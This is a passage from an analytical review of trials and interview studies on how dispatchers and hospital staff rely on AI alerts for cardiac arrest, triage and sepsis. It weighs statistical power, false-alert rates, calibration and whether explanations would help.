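The trial could easily have missed a useful effect. Blomberg and colleagues planned to analyse 712 arrests, enough to detect an improvement of ten percentage points. But dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the arrests when the alert was hidden, so the figure could have risen by only 9.5 points even if dispatchers had followed every alert. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 2.6 points, the researchers would have needed about 1,740 arrests in each group, more than five times as many as they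 had.

Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts they saw and done better on calls where the alert was hidden, which would have made the two groups more alike. Blomberg and colleagues say they should have given dispatchers more training, so insufficient training is a third possible reason for the result, besides the lack of explanations and the many false alerts. The trial cannot separate the three, because no group received explanations, fewer false alerts or better training.

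Removing the false alerts after randomisation also meant that the trial measured whether dispatchers followed right advice but not whether they followed wrong advice. Randomisation had split the false alerts into 2,122 that dispatchers saw and 2,161 that they did not, so the two groups could have been compared. If dispatchers sent full responses more often in the first group, the alerts were causing overreliance. Blomberg and colleagues report only the total for both groups together.

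Suppose that each alert had come with a reason, and that the reasons had let dispatchers discard half of the false alerts and none of the true ones. Of every 100 alerts, 17.8 true ones and 41.1 false ones would remain, raising the true share from 17.8% to about 30%. Acting on all the remaining alerts would mean sending about 14 ambulances for each extra arrest instead of 28. Discarding false alerts would not by itself have changed the trial's main outcome, which counted only real arrests. The explanations could have improved that outcome only if fewer false alarms had made dispatchers more willing to act on the remaining alerts.

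If the reasons instead made dispatchers discard half of all alerts, true and false alike, they would find 27 more arrests for about 760 ambulances, which is still 28 ambulances per arrest. Such an explanation would reduce reliance without improving calibration. It could even worsen calibration, because the 54 missed arrests presumably sounded least like arrests to dispatchers, who might therefore find the software's reasons least convincing in those calls.

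### Whether this system needs explanations

Amann and colleagues examined this system in four online workshops with specialists in medicine, computer science, law and ethics. Two of the people who ran the trial took part in the workshops and co-wrote the paper. The group compared keeping the software as a black box with having it explain its alerts.

If the alert software remained a black box, only excellent performance in trials could justify using it. The developers would have to show that it worked for every accent and dialect in Denmark, and it should make no prediction when it encountered one it could not process well enough. A trial succeeds only if dispatchers act on the alerts, but the evidence that would persuade them to do so is supposed to come from the trial. Amann and colleagues suggest teaching dispatchers the existing evidence in a course they help design.

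An algorithm such as LIME could highlight the words that most influenced an alert. The dispatcher might then notice that a phrase she had dismissed early in the call had become important, or that the software had reacted to something irrelevant. But the best explanations would probably require cooperation from the company that owns the model, and researchers would have to test whether the highlighting accurately showed what influenced the alert and whether dispatchers could use it in time.

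Amann and colleagues mainly argue that the software does not really support a decision without explanations. When a dispatcher disagrees with an alert that gives no reasons, she can obey it or ignore it, but she has nothing to weigh against her own view. They call this an "epistemic gap" and say it makes the decision "algorithm-driven", meaning that a person still decides but the software leaves her little room to do so. Knowing which words triggered the alert would let her treat it as a colleague's second opinion.

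The gap is narrower than this suggests, because the dispatcher can learn more about the patient by questioning the caller. Highlighted words come from a conversation she has just had, so they would help most if they prompted her to ask for new information.

Amann and colleagues also assume that dispatchers would use the keywords to judge quickly how reliable an alert was. In most of the experiments with written reasons and heat maps, people did not become better at telling right advice from wrong, and nobody has tested keywords with dispatchers. Amann and colleagues' conclusion is more cautious than their argument. They conclude that each system needs its own assessment, and they warn against laws that would require explainability or ban particular kinds of algorithm.

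### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

The Swedish trial dealt with less urgent calls. Several patients are often waiting when an ambulance becomes free, so a dispatcher has to choose between them. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested software that picks out the patient at highest risk, using the answers and notes that nurses recorded during the calls. The trial ran in two regions from February 2021 to December 2024 and covered 1,245 such choices, involving 2,764 patients.

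Dispatchers pressed a button to compare the waiting patients, and the system randomly showed or withheld its advice. A red mark meant higher confidence in the software's choice, and an orange mark meant lower confidence. Dispatchers could click for more information about the assessment. They then discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls.

Spangler and colleagues counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs turned out to be the worst, or tied for worst, on a standard hospital score.

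| | Advice hidden | Advice shown | If staff had always followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance went to the software's choice | 54.0% | 80.9% | 100% |
| Ambulance went to the sickest patient | 62.5% | 68.3% | 72.2% |

Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time, so the task was hard for everyone. The improvement from 62.5% to 68.3% was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). Spangler and colleagues warn that changing the random seed they used to fill in missing data could change whether it was significant. They also stopped the trial before reaching the planned 1,500 choices so that the study could be included in a doctoral thesis. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as high, compared with "some concerns" for the Copenhagen trial.

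The evidence that staff followed the advice is much stronger. Without seeing it, they would have disagreed with the software in 46% of cases. After seeing it, they chose someone else in only 19%. Following the advice every time would have raised accuracy by a further 3.9 percentage points. All of that gain would have come from the cases in which staff overruled the software, so its choice in those cases was correct about 20 percentage points more often than theirs.

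Dispatchers may have wanted the advice. The group that saw it was larger than chance would explain, and Spangler and colleagues suspect that some dispatchers repeated the comparison when the system did not show it. Those who saw the advice also sent the ambulance sooner, after a median of 96 seconds compared with 202 for those who did not.

These dispatchers had several reasons to be more receptive than those in Copenhagen. They asked for the advice, whereas a cardiac arrest alert interrupts a call. The ambulance was going to one of the patients either way, so following the advice did not require an extra one. They also had minutes to decide and colleagues to consult. None of these differences involves explanations, but the trials are too different for a comparison to show which differences mattered.

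The coloured marks had almost no effect on whether staff followed the software. Staff followed 81.7% of the confident recommendations and 80.3% of the others, although the confident ones identified the sickest patient 78.5% of the time and the others only 67.4%. This apparently poor calibration probably did little harm, because even the less confident recommendations were correct more often than dispatchers working without help, who were right 62.5% of the time. Spangler and colleagues calculated that if staff had followed only the confident recommendations and otherwise used their own judgement, they would have chosen the sickest patient 71.8% of the time, no better than if they had always followed the software. Dispatchers were apparently no better than the software in the cases where it was less confident, so the earlier formula predicts no gain from following it selectively.

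Spangler and colleagues found no statistically significant decline in how often staff followed the advice over time. The estimated odds of following it fell by about 2% a month (p = 0.07). If that decline is real, it would halve the odds in just under three years.

Evidence about AI triage inside emergency departments is weaker. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (2025) found six studies, each with between 146 and 22,272 patients. They were observational studies, cross-sectional evaluations and trials of systems under development. The Shanghai triage software described earlier was in daily use when Jiang and colleagues surveyed its users, but the survey covered nurses' attitudes, not whether triage had improved.

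### How hospital staff came to trust sepsis alerts

TREWS, an AI system used in hospitals, monitors patients' records and warns doctors and nurses when someone may be developing sepsis. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses about it at an American hospital in 2018 and 2019, after at least six months of use (*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, 2022).

To explain each alert, TREWS lists the measurements in the model beside it and stars those that mattered most. Staff rarely had time to explore features like this. None of them fully understood the model, and some wrongly believed it just checked whether readings had passed fixed limits. They did not think knowing the reasoning behind a particular alert would change their decisions.

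Staff had come to trust the system in other ways, by watching how it behaved with different kinds of patient and through recommendations from colleagues and heads of department. Some wanted to see how the developers had validated it, and one emergency physician would have checked whether the patients in those tests resembled his or her own. Staff could also question the developers and have the alerts adjusted to suit their unit. Much of this is transparency, but staff received it before or after making a decision, not while making it.

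The alerts were also easy to check. At the request of staff, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ failure before it raised an alert, so a doctor who went to the bedside could find something wrong. This made the warnings later. A dispatch service could hardly do the same, because the Copenhagen software was only about 20 seconds ahead of the dispatchers and any delay would use up that lead.

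Over two years, staff at five hospitals kept responding to the alerts. They recorded an assessment for 89% of 31,591 alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they assessed. That is about 1.6 false alerts for each true one, compared with 4.6 in Copenhagen. This gap may explain more of the difference in how the two systems were received than anything about explanations. The 38% may be too high, because the doctors who confirmed the diagnosis had seen the alert, whereas the Copenhagen alerts were checked against a registry. The interviews have weaknesses too, since they took place at one hospital where the system was popular, and one of the affiliations on the paper is Bayesian Health, the company that sells it.

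Sepsis Watch, at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, gave no explanations. Specialist nurses monitored a screen that showed every emergency patient's risk of sepsis as a coloured card, checked the records of those at high risk and telephoned the emergency physician. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews with eight of the nurses and seven physicians, which began four months after the launch.

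The nurses trusted the system much more than the physicians did, although it was equally opaque to both. The nurses had thorough in-person training, and the project team had sent them results showing how well the programme worked. They had also seen patients the system had flagged arrive in intensive care with sepsis. The physicians had heard about the system in meetings and emails, but they knew it mostly through phone calls that interrupted their work, often about patients they had already considered for sepsis. Several said they would trust it more if someone told them about cases it had caught and they had missed.

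This comparison suggests that people can come to trust a black box if they see its successes, but the two groups differed in too many ways to prove it. The nurses' new role also depended on the system, and some of those interviewed had helped design it. Meeting the physicians' request by telling them only about the cases they missed would raise their trust whether or not the system deserved it, so they should also hear about its false alerts and the cases it missed.

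Some physicians did ask the nurses why a patient who looked well had a high score, and the nurses could not tell them. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (2025), a review of what health workers say about treating sepsis, lists algorithms' lack of transparency and frequent false positives among the reasons some staff give for not accepting alerts. *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts* (2024) reports that staff in English hospitals treated the alerts as one more piece of information, not as a substitute for their own judgement.

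One physician at Duke identified a possible flaw in Sepsis Watch without being given any explanation: "Blood cultures seem to weigh very heavily in the algorithm." Doctors order this test when they suspect an infection, so a model that relies on it may only confirm what they already suspect. That seems to have happened with the Epic Sepsis Model. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that it identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. At one large American health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The physician at Duke may have been wrong about Sepsis Watch, having only a few memorable telephone calls as evidence.
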